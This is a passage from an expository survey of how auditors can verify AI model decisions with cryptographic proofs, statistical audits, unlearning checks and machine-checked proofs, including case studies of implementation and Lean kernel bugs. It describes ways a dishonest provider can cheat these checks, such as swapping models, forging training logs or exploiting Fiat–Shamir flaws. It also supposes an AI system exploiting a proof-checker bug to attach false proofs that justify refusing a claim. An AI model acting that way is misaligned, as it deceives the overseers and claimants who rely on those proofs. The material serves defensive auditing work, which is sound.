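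Anchuri and colleagues support both conditions with experiments. They compared two image classifiers, one trained on dogs and cats and the other on dogs and squirrels, along 176,100 random paths through 3,522 dog pictures. They also compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 text sequences. The models differed measurably on every path. In a harder test, the researchers tried to forge activations that would fit the genuine Llama model, but none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

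None of this covers a provider that is free to commit to any activations it likes. Such a provider can falsify one neuron in a layer of N and compute honestly from there, and checking a single path finds the false neuron with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 neurons wide, so a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that the guarantee extends to any cheat when a model has only two possible outputs, as the insurer's does, but their own limit of 1/N seems to apply there too, because the attack does not depend on the number of outputs.

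Anchuri and colleagues propose the protocol for audits, for services with many repeated queries, and for providers who face penalties. If using a cheap model saves the provider one cent per response and the client catches 1% of cheats, a penalty of just over a dollar per detected cheat is enough to deter cheating. If a false refusal saves the provider £4,000 and the chance of detection is 1 in 4,096, the penalty has to exceed £16 million.

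### A premise about models and a premise about hardness

The path test is fast because it replaces cryptographic assumptions with what Anchuri and colleagues call "separability assumptions". It still needs a binding commitment, but the claim that a false answer will show up along a path depends on how neural networks behave.

A hardness assumption, such as the collision resistance of a hash function, covers every cheater with limited computing power, including one who designs an attack around it. Trace separation describes typical models on typical inputs, but a cheating provider can choose an unusual substitute, and might train one to imitate the certified model's activations.

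The safety margins also differ. A designer can make collisions less likely by using a longer hash. Following more paths reduces ε_tst but not ε_sep, which depends on the models.

Experiments also support much weaker numbers than cryptographic bounds do. If a test succeeds on 25 independent text sequences, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 11% of such sequences. The 3,522 pictures lower that figure to about 0.1%, still far above 2⁻⁴⁰. No theorem closes that gap, as Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge, and each new kind of model needs new measurements. However, an auditor can run those measurements on the exact model the insurer uses, whereas no experiment can establish that a hash function is collision-resistant.

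An error in Song's measurements is less serious than one in the path test's. If some cheat produces less bad work than expected, FlashProve-Next's bound on bad work remains true, though it limits that cheat less. In the path test, the measured quantity ε_sep is part of the error bound, so a wrong measurement makes the bound wrong.

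## Dispute: is the proven property the one people want?

Suppose the insurer gives the auditor a sound proof that its committed model decided 990 of 1,000 test claims correctly. The auditor wants to know how the model will treat next year's claimants, and the proof does not cover them. Other sound proofs have similar gaps. A proof about an integer version of a model may not describe the floating-point model that decided a claim, and a proof that a refusal follows from the rules does not show that the rules are right.

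In their July 2026 analysis of cryptographic model certification, Luck and colleagues precisely define the gap between test data and future cases and give a partial fix.

### A score on one dataset

Luck and colleagues use a predicate f to describe what a certificate proves, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For accuracy, f(h, S) = 1 if the model h wrongly decides at most a fraction t of the claims in the dataset S. A fairness predicate can compare approval rates between two groups. A training predicate can check that an agreed procedure produces h from the committed training data.

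The provider commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that the model passes f on the audit data. The audit data are part of the statement proved, so soundness guarantees only that the model passes on those data.

The auditor wants a different property, F, which concerns the whole population of claims the model will decide. For accuracy, F(h) = 1 if the true error rate is at most t. The true error rate is the probability that h wrongly decides a claim drawn at random from that population.

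A score on 1,000 random claims is a good estimate of the true error rate if the provider fixed the model before anyone drew the claims. If the provider had the claims first, the estimate may be very bad, because many different models do well on any given 1,000 claims and some of them do badly on all other claims. A provider that picks one of those models can pass f and fail F with a proof that contains no false statement. Even an honest team can get an inflated score by tuning its model against a public test set for months.

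In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model certified as more than 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same population.

### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed to this problem.

In three of the six, the provider controls the data that the guarantee depends on. Confidential-PROFITT certifies fairness on the training data, but assumes the provider commits to that data honestly. P2NIA lets the provider supply the audit data. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training preserved people's privacy, but the provider chooses what to train on.

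The other three prove accuracy: a scheme for decision trees by Zhang and colleagues, zkCNN for image classifiers, and ezDPS for several older kinds of model. They are vulnerable if the audit data are public, and their papers suggest using public data.

The remaining three schemes resist the problem in different ways. Kang and colleagues make the provider commit to its model before the client reveals the test data. Both sides also put down a deposit, which the provider loses if it cannot prove the promised accuracy. FairProof needs no test set because it gives each client a fairness certificate about that client's own case, but it offers no assurance before the model is in use. OATH checks fairness on real clients' queries, assuming that clients, provider and auditor do not collude. Even these three establish facts only about the data they check, without a formal guarantee for the wider population.

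Audits without cryptography have the same weakness. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) points out that if the audited company chooses which records the auditor sees, the fairness score describes those records and may not describe all of the company's decisions.

### The defence of the earlier schemes

The earlier schemes do prove the properties claimed for them, and Luck and colleagues stress that they found no technical error in them. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define soundness for a particular dataset, meaning that a provider cannot get a proof accepted if the committed decision tree does not have the stated accuracy on that dataset. The theorem does not guarantee the same accuracy for future customers.

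For some audits, a fact about particular data is exactly what people want. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system for auditing individual predictions after the fact. A client receives a short cryptographic receipt that ties the prediction to the model and its training data. The client can later request an audit, such as an explanation of the decision. Several computers then run the audit jointly on the private data, using secure multi-party computation, which hides the data from each of them. Arc guarantees that the audit uses the original training data, model and prediction. That guarantee is enough for a claimant who disputes one refusal, because the audit concerns only that case.

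The defence is weaker for zkCNN and ezDPS. According to Luck and colleagues, the papers on both schemes suggest proving accuracy on public data but never define what security the accuracy proof should have. The earlier theorems still hold, but an auditor who followed that suggestion would get a certificate with the same gap between what is proven and what people want.

### Commit first, then draw the test

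The repair that Luck and colleagues propose mostly changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws n fresh claims at random from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes f on those claims.

The provider can no longer fit the model to the test, because it has to commit before the test exists. Several of the earlier schemes can supply the proof in step 3.

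A finite sample still can't establish F exactly. A model with a true error rate of 5.01% passes almost as often as one with 5%. Luck and colleagues therefore add a slightly weaker property, F̃ ("F-tilde"), and guarantee that instead. For accuracy with a margin δ, the three conditions are:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F, what the auditor wants | True error rate at most t |
| f, what the proof checks | Error rate on the sample at most t + δ |
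| F̃, what a pass guarantees | True error rate at most t + 2δ |

The guarantee is called F̃-relaxed knowledge soundness. Cryptographers define knowledge soundness with an extractor, an efficient procedure that runs the provider's program and recovers the data the provider must hold. Here the extractor must recover either a model that matches the commitment and satisfies F̃, or two different openings of the same commitment. It must succeed with probability at least the provider's probability of passing, minus a small error. Nobody can feasibly find two openings of a binding commitment, so a provider that passes more often than this error allows must hold a model that satisfies F̃.

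The theorem needs two facts about the sample. For every fixed model, a random sample must

- fail a model that satisfies F with probability at most p₁, and
- pass a model that does not satisfy F̃ with probability at most p₂.

Let κ be the knowledge error of the proof system in step 3. If the commitment is binding, the protocol has F̃-relaxed knowledge soundness with error κ + p₂, and an honest provider whose model satisfies F passes with probability at least 1 − p₁. The protocol is also zero-knowledge if the commitment is hiding, the underlying proof is zero-knowledge and p₁ is negligible.

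A short commitment matches many models, so in principle the provider could decide which one to use after seeing the claims. The proof would be easy if each commitment matched only one model, because the model would then be fixed before the auditor drew the sample, and a model that does not satisfy F̃ would pass with probability at most p₂.

To deal with this, the extractor runs the provider on one sample and recovers a model. It then rewinds the provider to just after the commitment and tries new samples until it recovers a model again. If the two models differ, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways and broken the binding property. If they are the same, that model has passed a test drawn after the model was fixed. A model that does not satisfy F̃ passes such a test with probability at most p₂.

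### What a pass means for the insurer

For accuracy, Luck and colleagues use a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality to show that p₁ and p₂ are each at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With n = 10,000 claims and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = −8, so the bound is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. The insurer commits to its model, receives 10,000 fresh claims and has to prove that the model gets no more than 700 of them wrong. If the true error rate is 5% or less, the insurer fails with probability at most 0.0007. If it is above 9%, the insurer passes with probability at most 0.0007, plus the much smaller chance of a cryptographic failure. Between 5% and 9%, the theorem gives no guarantee about the audit's result.

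The 0.0007 figure is the chance that a bad model passes one audit, not the chance that a certified model is bad. An insurer that could retake the audit 1,000 times with fresh samples might have up to a 49% chance of getting a bad model through. The auditor therefore has to count attempts, as a verifier of sampled computations does.

The sample is the weakest part of this guarantee. The auditor would need about 35,500 claims to reduce its error to 2⁻⁴⁰, a level that cryptographers might accept. Halving δ to 0.01 while keeping the error at 0.0007 takes 40,000 claims. However, Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the sample needed when errors are rare. The Chernoff bound, a sharper standard bound, gives 0.0007 in this example with about 2,800 claims. A smaller sample reduces the work of producing the proof, which grows with the number of claims.

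With a true error rate of 9%, an insurer that makes 400 decisions a day could still get 36 of them wrong. All 36 could be wrongful refusals, because this predicate counts wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals equally. The errors could also fall mostly on one kind of claimant. If tenants make 1% of claims, wrongly refusing all of their claims adds at most one percentage point to the overall error rate.

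The auditor can also certify fairness, but this takes more data. Luck and colleagues give a similar bound for the gap in approval rates between two groups. The probability of error is at most 4e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of sampled people in the smaller group, and a pass guarantees a true gap of at most t + 4δ. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from the smaller group and δ is 0.02, the bound is 1.8, which guarantees nothing. With 10,000 claims from that group, it is about 0.0013. A random sample would need about 100,000 claims to include that many, although sampling the two groups separately would reduce the total to 20,000.

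### What the repair leaves unsolved

The insurer sees the audit data in step 2, so the auditor can't use the same data to test the insurer's next model. Every fresh sample also needs a correct answer for each claim. If an expert takes 15 minutes per claim, 10,000 claims take 2,500 hours.

The auditor could share this cost among several insurers with similar customers, as long as they all commit before any of them sees the data. With ten insurers, the chance that any bad model passes is at most ten times 0.0007, or 0.7%. Luck and colleagues mention two other options: keeping the audit data hidden with secure multi-party computation, or auditing continuously on real queries.

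Guarantees about the privacy of training data are harder to repair. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by adding random noise during training. A provider can prove that it ran this procedure, but the privacy guarantee also depends on assumptions about the training data, which the auditor never sees. Drawing fresh audit data does not test those assumptions, and measuring privacy by experiment takes a lot of computation. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the provider could prove that every record came from a different person. They leave an efficient version and a proof of its security to future work.

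The theorem also assumes that future claims will come from the same population as the audit data. Suppose the model wrongly decides 50% of burst-pipe claims and 4% of all others. If burst pipes make up 2% of claims, its error rate is 4.9%, which meets the auditor's target. If a hard winter raises their share to 20%, the error rate rises to 13.2%. The model is the same and the proof is still valid, but the certified error rate no longer applies to the claims the model is deciding.

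An auditor can limit this problem by monitoring how the mix of claims changes. The error rate can rise by at most the statistical distance between the old and new populations, which is 0.18 in this example. This bound is too loose to replace a new audit after a large change, but it could show that a small change does not matter.

### Proving that a record is gone

The same dispute arises over deleting training data. European privacy law lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, but a model trained on that data may retain its influence. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the deleted records, while approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to save money. Either way, the customer wants evidence that the deletion happened.

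The final weights can't provide that evidence. Suppose the insurer's model is a single number, the average cost of a burst-pipe claim, trained on three claims of £2,000, £4,000 and £6,000. The model is £4,000. If the customer with the £4,000 claim asks for deletion and the insurer retrains on the other two, the new model is also £4,000, so nobody can tell from the model whether the insurer retrained it.

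Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this problem extends to neural networks. These learn in many small steps, each of which averages the effects of a batch of records. Different batches can have almost the same average effect, so the same weights can come from different datasets. A log of the training run does not establish which dataset was used. A verifier who repeats steps from the log has to accept small rounding differences, so a dishonest trainer may be able to produce a log that omits the deleted record and still passes.

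The statement "some training run without this record leads to these weights" can thus be true even if the insurer never did such a run. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it used to delete the data. They consider proofs of computation promising for this purpose but insufficient, because a trainer could substitute the data and then correctly prove the computation on it. An auditor would also need to control where the data came from.

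Later work suggests that false logs are easier to catch than this result implies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that the errors in such logs were often several orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences between repeated runs. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of those normal differences would therefore reject the logs. Baluta and colleagues had earlier proposed allowing no difference at all, which Suliman and colleagues consider impractical unless the verifier has the original hardware and software.

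In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) support the optimistic view with a theorem about the set of possible records whose effect on a training step is within ε of the deleted record's effect. Under mild conditions, the size of this set shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2) or faster, where d is the number of values in a record and r depends on the model. If d − r is 10, reducing ε tenfold makes the set at least 100,000 times smaller. A randomly drawn record is therefore extremely unlikely to be a substitute for the deleted one, and Dixit and colleagues expect statistical tests to expose artificial substitutes.

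This argument may be weaker for insurance files, where natural substitutes are common. Two flats damaged by the same burst pipe can produce nearly identical claims. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system that proves retraining in zero knowledge. The trainer commits to bits that switch off the deleted data in every calculation. The bits can cover whole records or single fields, so an insurer could use them to prove it had removed postcodes from all its training records.

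Publicly verifiable randomness then determines the batches, so the trainer can't pick convenient ones. A further proof flags records whose effect is too similar to the deleted record's. But if a neighbour's nearly identical claim is genuine, the insurer is entitled to keep it, and much of the deleted claim's influence stays in the model.

Many deletion checks test the model's answers rather than relying on training logs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that answers consistent with deletion do not show that the model has changed internally, and they propose examining its internal representations. A check can also wrongly suggest that deletion failed. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compared financial models trained with and without a particular year of data. In some cases they behaved almost identically because the models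 had memorised little from that year. If a test finds no difference, the deletion may therefore have failed, or there may have been little to delete.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual evaluations give users no direct evidence of deletion and treats such evidence as a separate requirement for unlearning methods. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) has the narrower aim of testing by experiment whether a method delivers its claimed guarantee. This fits the conclusion of Thudi and colleagues because the test examines the procedure instead of one finished model.

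The insurer and the customer have to agree on what deletion means before choosing any of these checks. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes record deletion, which removes a training record's influence, from content erasure, which makes a piece of text impossible to recover from the model. Verifiers in current use measure content erasure. A customer worried that the model might repeat their medical details wants content erasure, and retraining without their file may not achieve it if the same details appear in someone else's. A customer who objects to the insurer using their past claims to judge new ones wants record deletion, and testing what the model can repeat does not establish that the record's influence is gone.

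## Dispute: does the running code match the theorem?

A security theorem is about a protocol on paper, but the claimant relies on a program that implements it. Even if the theorem is true and covers exactly the right property, mistakes in the implementation can make the program insecure.

### From the paper to the processor

A careful project has several versions of its protocol. Cryptographers describe it in a paper. Some teams restate it as a formal model in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, so that a computer can check proofs about it. Programmers implement it in a language such as C++ or Rust, and a compiler turns that source code into processor instructions.

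Sable's rounding check shows how errors can enter. It accepts that 29/8 rounds to 4 because 29 + 4 = 8·4 + 1 and the remainder, 1, is between 0 and 7.

Suppose the formal model's definition of "correctly rounded" allows remainders from 0 to 8. Then 28/8, which is 3.5, can round to 4 with remainder 0 or to 3 with remainder 8. A program that accepts both answers meets this definition, and Lean will confirm this.

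Even if the definition is right, the programmer might forget to check the remainder's range. The prover could then claim that 29/8 rounds to 100, because 33 = 8·100 − 767. An insurer could use this to steer the calculation towards a refusal. Honest proofs would still pass, so everyday use would not expose the mistake.

Compilers have bugs, and a claimant may receive a program built from different source code. If the insurer supplies the checking program, it could supply one that accepts everything.

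### Two failures in 2026

Zcash is a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. Inside its Orchard pool, these proofs are supposed to guarantee that nobody spends money that doesn't exist. On 29 May 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby found that the equations behind the proofs did not enforce everything their designers intended. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, by Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, says that anyone who knew of the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins in the pool without detection. The flaw had been there since May 2022. Hornby found it with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. Developers fixed the flaw within days. Bloomberg reported that the currency lost about half its value after the public disclosure on 4 June.

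Nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone exploited the flaw before then. In a currency with public balances, an auditor could add them up and compare the total with the number of coins issued. Orchard hides balances to protect Zcash users' privacy, so an auditor can't do this. A counterfeit payment would also have carried a proof that looked like any other.

Wilcox and colleagues think earlier abuse is unlikely, because experts missed the flaw during years of scrutiny and it took a specialist with new AI tools to find it. This is a judgement about who else was looking, and they advise users not to rely on it.

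Their proposed remedy, an upgrade called Ironwood, would protect the current supply and let users verify that it is sound, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had counterfeited coins in the past. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* explains that coins could no longer circulate inside the old pool. They could only leave it, through a counter that blocks withdrawals beyond the 4.5 million coins that legitimately belong there. A sound total still wouldn't protect every owner. A commenter on the original announcement worried that a counterfeiter could move fake coins out before the real owners moved theirs.

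An insurer would have no such total to check. If a flaw had let false proofs of refusals pass for four years, at 400 decisions a day, about 584,000 decisions would be in doubt, and counting them would not reveal which were wrong. However, the insurer holds all the hidden data itself, whereas Zcash's is spread among its users. The insurer could therefore prove every decision again with the repaired program, provided the commitments were still sound and it had kept the claim files. At FlashProve's speed, this would take about two months on one chip.

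The other failure concerned OpenVM, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, so developers don't have to design a new protocol for each task. In July, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditing tool had found a critical error in a library for programs that run on OpenVM. The library performs a check that many signature and proof schemes depend on, and a dishonest prover could make the check accept a false result. OpenVM has fixed the error.

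OpenVM's proof system was not at fault. Suppose the insurer had used the library to check the plumber's signature on a report, then proved in OpenVM that the check succeeded. The proof would have been valid, because the program did accept the signature, but the signature could have been forged.

Chaliasos and Pham point out that two modules can each be provably secure but insecure when combined. General-purpose AI models had earlier examined the same code and found nothing exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham suspect those models struggled to track what each module assumed about the others.

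### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Many developers see machine-checked proofs as the answer to such errors, and Shielded Labs, the Zcash developer that hired Hornby, is starting to verify Orchard this way. The proof assistant's kernel checks each step of the proof. A circuit is the set of equations that a prover has to satisfy. The company Axiom had an AI agent prove in Lean that its circuits for two standard hash functions meet the published standards. The proof rules out missing checks in those two circuits, provided that the translation of the circuits into Lean and the Lean version of the standards are both correct.

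Anthropic's FlashProve is the most relevant example for AI. Its developers wrote a fast verifier in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean as a reference. The table lists the support for each part, as reported by Help Net Security and Solberg, and the likely effect of an error there.

| Part | Support | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Lean proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge | Break any of the three, if a definition is wrong |
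| Slow Lean verifier | Lean proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem | Accept a false proof, if a definition or the compiler is wrong |
| Fast C++ verifier | Tests, including agreement with the slow verifier on every test proof | Accept a false proof |
| Prover | Tests and ordinary review | Make honest proofs fail, or leak the weights |
| Agreement of paper, Lean model and code | People reading and comparing them | Make the theorem describe a different system |

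The C++ verifier's agreement with the Lean one is good evidence, but only for the proofs that the team tried, and a cheater would look for one that nobody had tried. A claimant could reasonably use the fast C++ verifier for an ordinary letter, and a court could run the slow Lean one if the case came to trial.

The claimant has less need to scrutinize the prover's code, since soundness holds whatever program a cheater runs. The insurer has more reason to worry about it, because if the prover fails to choose its masking values at random, the proofs could reveal the model even though a proof checked in Lean shows that the protocol is zero-knowledge.

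FlashProve's developers do not promise that the paper, the Lean model and the code all agree. They provide a visual tool to help people read the Lean statements. Ticong adds that the public repository is an unmaintained research artifact, so anyone who adopts the code would have to find and fix later errors.

Solberg lists a machine-checked proof of Sable's protocol as future work. Song has 28 Lean files for FlashProve-Next, which cover parts such as the sampling bound and contain no unfinished proofs. But the newest and fastest prover still lacks a proof of zero knowledge, which Song marks as an open question, so no version yet has both that prover's speed and the full privacy guarantee.

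Some teams are trying to close the gap between model and code by verifying the code itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate production Rust code into Lean, where AI systems then prove it correct. A June presentation from Lean (2026) reports that Microsoft verifies Rust code for its cryptographic library as its engineers wrote it, without asking them to use a simplified form of the language. This approach replaces the programmer's translation by hand with a translation program, which must also be correct.

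### The SP1 verification

SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM from the company Succinct, proves the execution of programs written for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify the machine's entire core, covering 62 instructions. The theorems compare SP1's equations for each instruction with the official RISC-V specification.

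The Ethereum Foundation's review, by Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62. The other 11 had the following gaps:

| Instructions | Gap |
|---|---|
| 6 that load data from memory | The proofs depend on unfinished steps, and 4 of them also use the wrong specification |
| 3 of various kinds | No theorem |
| 1 comparison | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other |
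| 1 jump | The theorem assumes away valid inputs that SP1 mishandles |

A theorem with contradictory assumptions is true only because no case satisfies them. For example, anyone could prove that the insurer's model is fair to every claimant whose claim it both approves and refuses, because there are no such claimants. In SP1, a copying mistake had produced such a theorem. Once the reviewers corrected the mistake, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so the instruction had worked properly all along.

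The jump instruction did have an error, which a standard test suite found: the prover crashed on some valid inputs. Nobody could use this to get a false proof accepted, but an honest provider could not have produced a true proof for those inputs. The verification covered only soundness, so even a flawless verification could have missed the error. Like a stop in Sable, such a crash would give the insurer an excuse to withhold a decision it disliked. Succinct fixed the error in its next release.

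The 51 good theorems each cover a single step of one instruction. Concluding that a whole program ran correctly also requires trusting the parts that connect the steps, such as memory handling. Gunton credits Succinct for listing these parts as unverified in its announcement, but calls other statements in the announcement significantly misleading. The project also did not record which version of SP1 it had translated into Lean, so users could not tell whether the theorems applied to the version they had installed.

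These problems are fixable. Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system and rebuilding the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists another SP1 verification that addresses some of the gaps, with proofs that SP1 accepts correct inputs and that the equations in Lean are exactly those SP1's Rust code produces.

Neither kind of SP1 proof would have caught an error like OpenVM's, because a zkVM can execute every instruction correctly while running a program with a faulty library.

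### Who checks the checker?

The editor, the proof-search tools and the compiler are outside a proof assistant's kernel. A mistake in a search tool normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects the resulting bad proof. An error in the kernel is more serious because it can cause the kernel to accept a false theorem.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. The release notes from Lean (2026) confirm that the kernel error responsible could make any statement appear proved. The error also affected people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

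An independently written checker called nanoda did not have this error, but a week-old version of it accepted the disproof because of an unrelated error. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the Lean developers conclude that independent checkers still help, because the disproof needed two different errors to pass both programs. People have to keep both programs up to date. Another unofficial checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's error because it had adapted that part of the kernel's design.

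Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel error, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code alongside the kernel, and it did not affect comparator. Lean's August release fixed several more kernel errors, including one that did affect comparator.

An error outside the kernel matters when a proof relies on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes such an error in a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole text. A proof that uses both results reaches a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. This works only if the proof relies on compiled code being correct, and Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions, where a careful reader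 can see it.

FlashProve's slow verifier depends less visibly on compiled code. The theorem is about the verifier's logical definition, but a court would run the compiled program, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the compiler, whether or not the list of assumptions includes it.

Other proof assistants besides Lean have had such errors. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found them in Isabelle and many others, and Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical errors in past versions.

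A kernel error in Rocq would be especially serious for proof-carrying output, where Avni and colleagues have validators check a proof before anyone acts on an answer. Suppose a claim arrives 20 days after the damage, inside the 60-day limit. An AI system that exploited the error could attach a false proof that the rule requires refusing the claim, and the validators would accept it. Ten independent validators would give no more protection than one if they all ran the same version of Rocq. They would also need a checker with a different design or, for a rule this simple, a program that counts the days.

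The record would still help afterwards, because it commits the insurer to both the proof and the validator's version. Once Rocq's developers had fixed the error, an auditor could open every record from the affected version and recheck the proofs. False proofs should then fail, but some valid ones might too, since software updates can break old proofs, so people would have to examine the failures. This is a much better position than Zcash's, although the recheck would happen after the refusal letters had been sent.

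The danger from a kernel error depends on who writes the proof. FlashProve's developers wanted their theorem to be true and were unlikely to exploit a kernel error by accident. With proof-carrying output, the party under suspicion supplies a new proof for each decision and can search for an error to exploit.

Proofs written by AI for an honest team fall in between. Klaus and colleagues argue that AI provers cannot compromise soundness, because the kernel checks everything they produce. The errors of that summer weaken this argument, especially if training rewards a model for any proof that passes. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) records a $256 bet between two practitioners on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass comparator and experts will then fail to find the flaw within 48 hours. Both expect more soundness errors in Lean, but the one betting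 against thinks experts have enough ways to inspect a suspicious proof to find the flaw in time.

### What people still have to read

Supporters of machine-checked proofs say the proofs greatly reduce how much people have to read. Succinct tested this on VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to existing proof systems, whose security rested on about thirty pages of new, unreviewed mathematics. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs with little help. Nobody had to read those proofs line by line, since Lean would reject a wrong one. The whole effort took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for experts working by hand.

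It also found that the paper wrongly claimed perfect zero knowledge for one protocol, which achieves only statistical zero knowledge. Dalal says the difference has no effect in practice, but the error was hidden in thirty pages of dense argument.

Most of the human work went into the definitions and theorem statements, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol. Claude made mistakes there that Lean could not detect. It sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which can completely change what a statement means. For example, "for every claim, there exists an insurer that would pay it" is much weaker than "there exists an insurer that would pay every claim". Claude also defined cheaters who, partway through a protocol, knew less than a real cheater would. A theorem about such a cheater can be true even if a real one could break the protocol. Dalal recommends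 that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to AI.

The SP1 review supports this advice. Its 11 gaps all came from statements, assumptions and unfinished work, and none came from a kernel error. A reader could find them without following any completed proof. Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks found several by having an AI agent list each theorem's assumptions and conclusions and compare them with the RISC-V specification.

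Machine-checked proofs are therefore useful to the insurer's auditor, but the auditor still needs to read the definitions of the cheater, the model and an accepted proof. The auditor also has to establish that the theorem covers the version of the verifier that claimants use, since it does not cover FlashProve's C++ verifier.

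## Dispute: can the assumptions be relied on?

Correct code for a true theorem still fails if one of the theorem's assumptions is false. In 1868 the mathematician Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called the Vigenère cipher unbreakable because mathematicians had failed to break it for more than three centuries. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022), a German officer had broken it five years earlier in a book that few people noticed. Nobody has proved that the insurer's hashes and signatures are hard to break, so people trust them for much the same reason that Dodgson trusted the cipher, although far more people have tried to break them.

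### The sceptics and the defence

The elliptic-curve cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that the language of theorems and proofs often misleads people about how safe a system is. One of their examples is OAEP, a method of preparing messages for encryption. Its security proof had been published for about seven years when Victor Shoup found that it did not establish what people thought it did.

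They also object to loose reductions. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who can forge the insurer's signature with probability ε, after computing q hashes, can factor a large number with probability ε/q. If nobody can factor with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰ in the time available, and q is 2⁶⁰, the theorem guarantees only that ε is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A paper could still truthfully state that its scheme is secure if factoring is hard.

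Cormac Herley of Microsoft made a different complaint in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a precaution is necessary, and precautions accumulate. If the insurer runs its log without outside witnesses for ten years and no fraud comes to light, a company that sells witness services can still reply that fraud went unnoticed.

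Defenders of security proofs can accept most of this. A theorem that says "under these assumptions, nobody can do that" claims that a measure is sufficient, and Herley agrees that a single attack can correct such a claim. An auditor can also use a written list of assumptions to see where a proof might fail. For example, the hash inside Kim's Merkle trees is not collision-resistant, so the usual argument that a root fixes its entries fails. Kim instead assumes that nobody can give two different entries valid paths at the same position, and identifies the one result that needs this assumption. If it were false, an auditor could discard that result and keep the others.

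Between January 2025 and October 2026, three beliefs that cryptographers or complexity theorists had relied on turned out to be false. These cases are a test of how well the defence works.

### Fiat–Shamir and a standard protocol

Before 2025, Fiat–Shamir attacks that work with every real hash function had succeeded only against contrived protocols. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents the first such attack on a standard protocol, a GKR-based succinct argument already in practical use. For any hash function the designer picks, there is a circuit for which a cheater can produce an accepted proof of a false statement.

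Their second result matters more to an auditor because it means that testing a circuit's outputs can't show whether proofs about it are safe. For any circuit and any output the cheater wants, they can construct another circuit that behaves identically on every input, together with an accepted proof that it gave that output. An auditor could run the insurer's circuit on a million claims, find every answer correct, and still receive a valid-looking proof of a refusal that the circuit never made.

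The result threatens deployments where the prover also writes or chooses the circuit. The theorems in the random oracle model still hold. One precaution is to make the hash too complex for any permitted circuit to compute. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another in 2025. Their modified transform adds a new kind of computational puzzle and resists the known attacks of this type. Kim, writing about GKR in November 2026, claims bounds only for the interactive protocol.

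Solberg's Sable also combines GKR, which it uses for table lookups, with the Fiat–Shamir transform. But the model's published architecture fixes the equations, so an insurer could not substitute its own circuit. The insurer could still choose the weights of a model it trained, and no theorem covers weights designed for this purpose. It would be sensible for the auditor to require that someone other than the insurer write the circuit, and that the insurer commit to its model before it has any reason to care about a particular claim.

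### The error bound that nobody had proved

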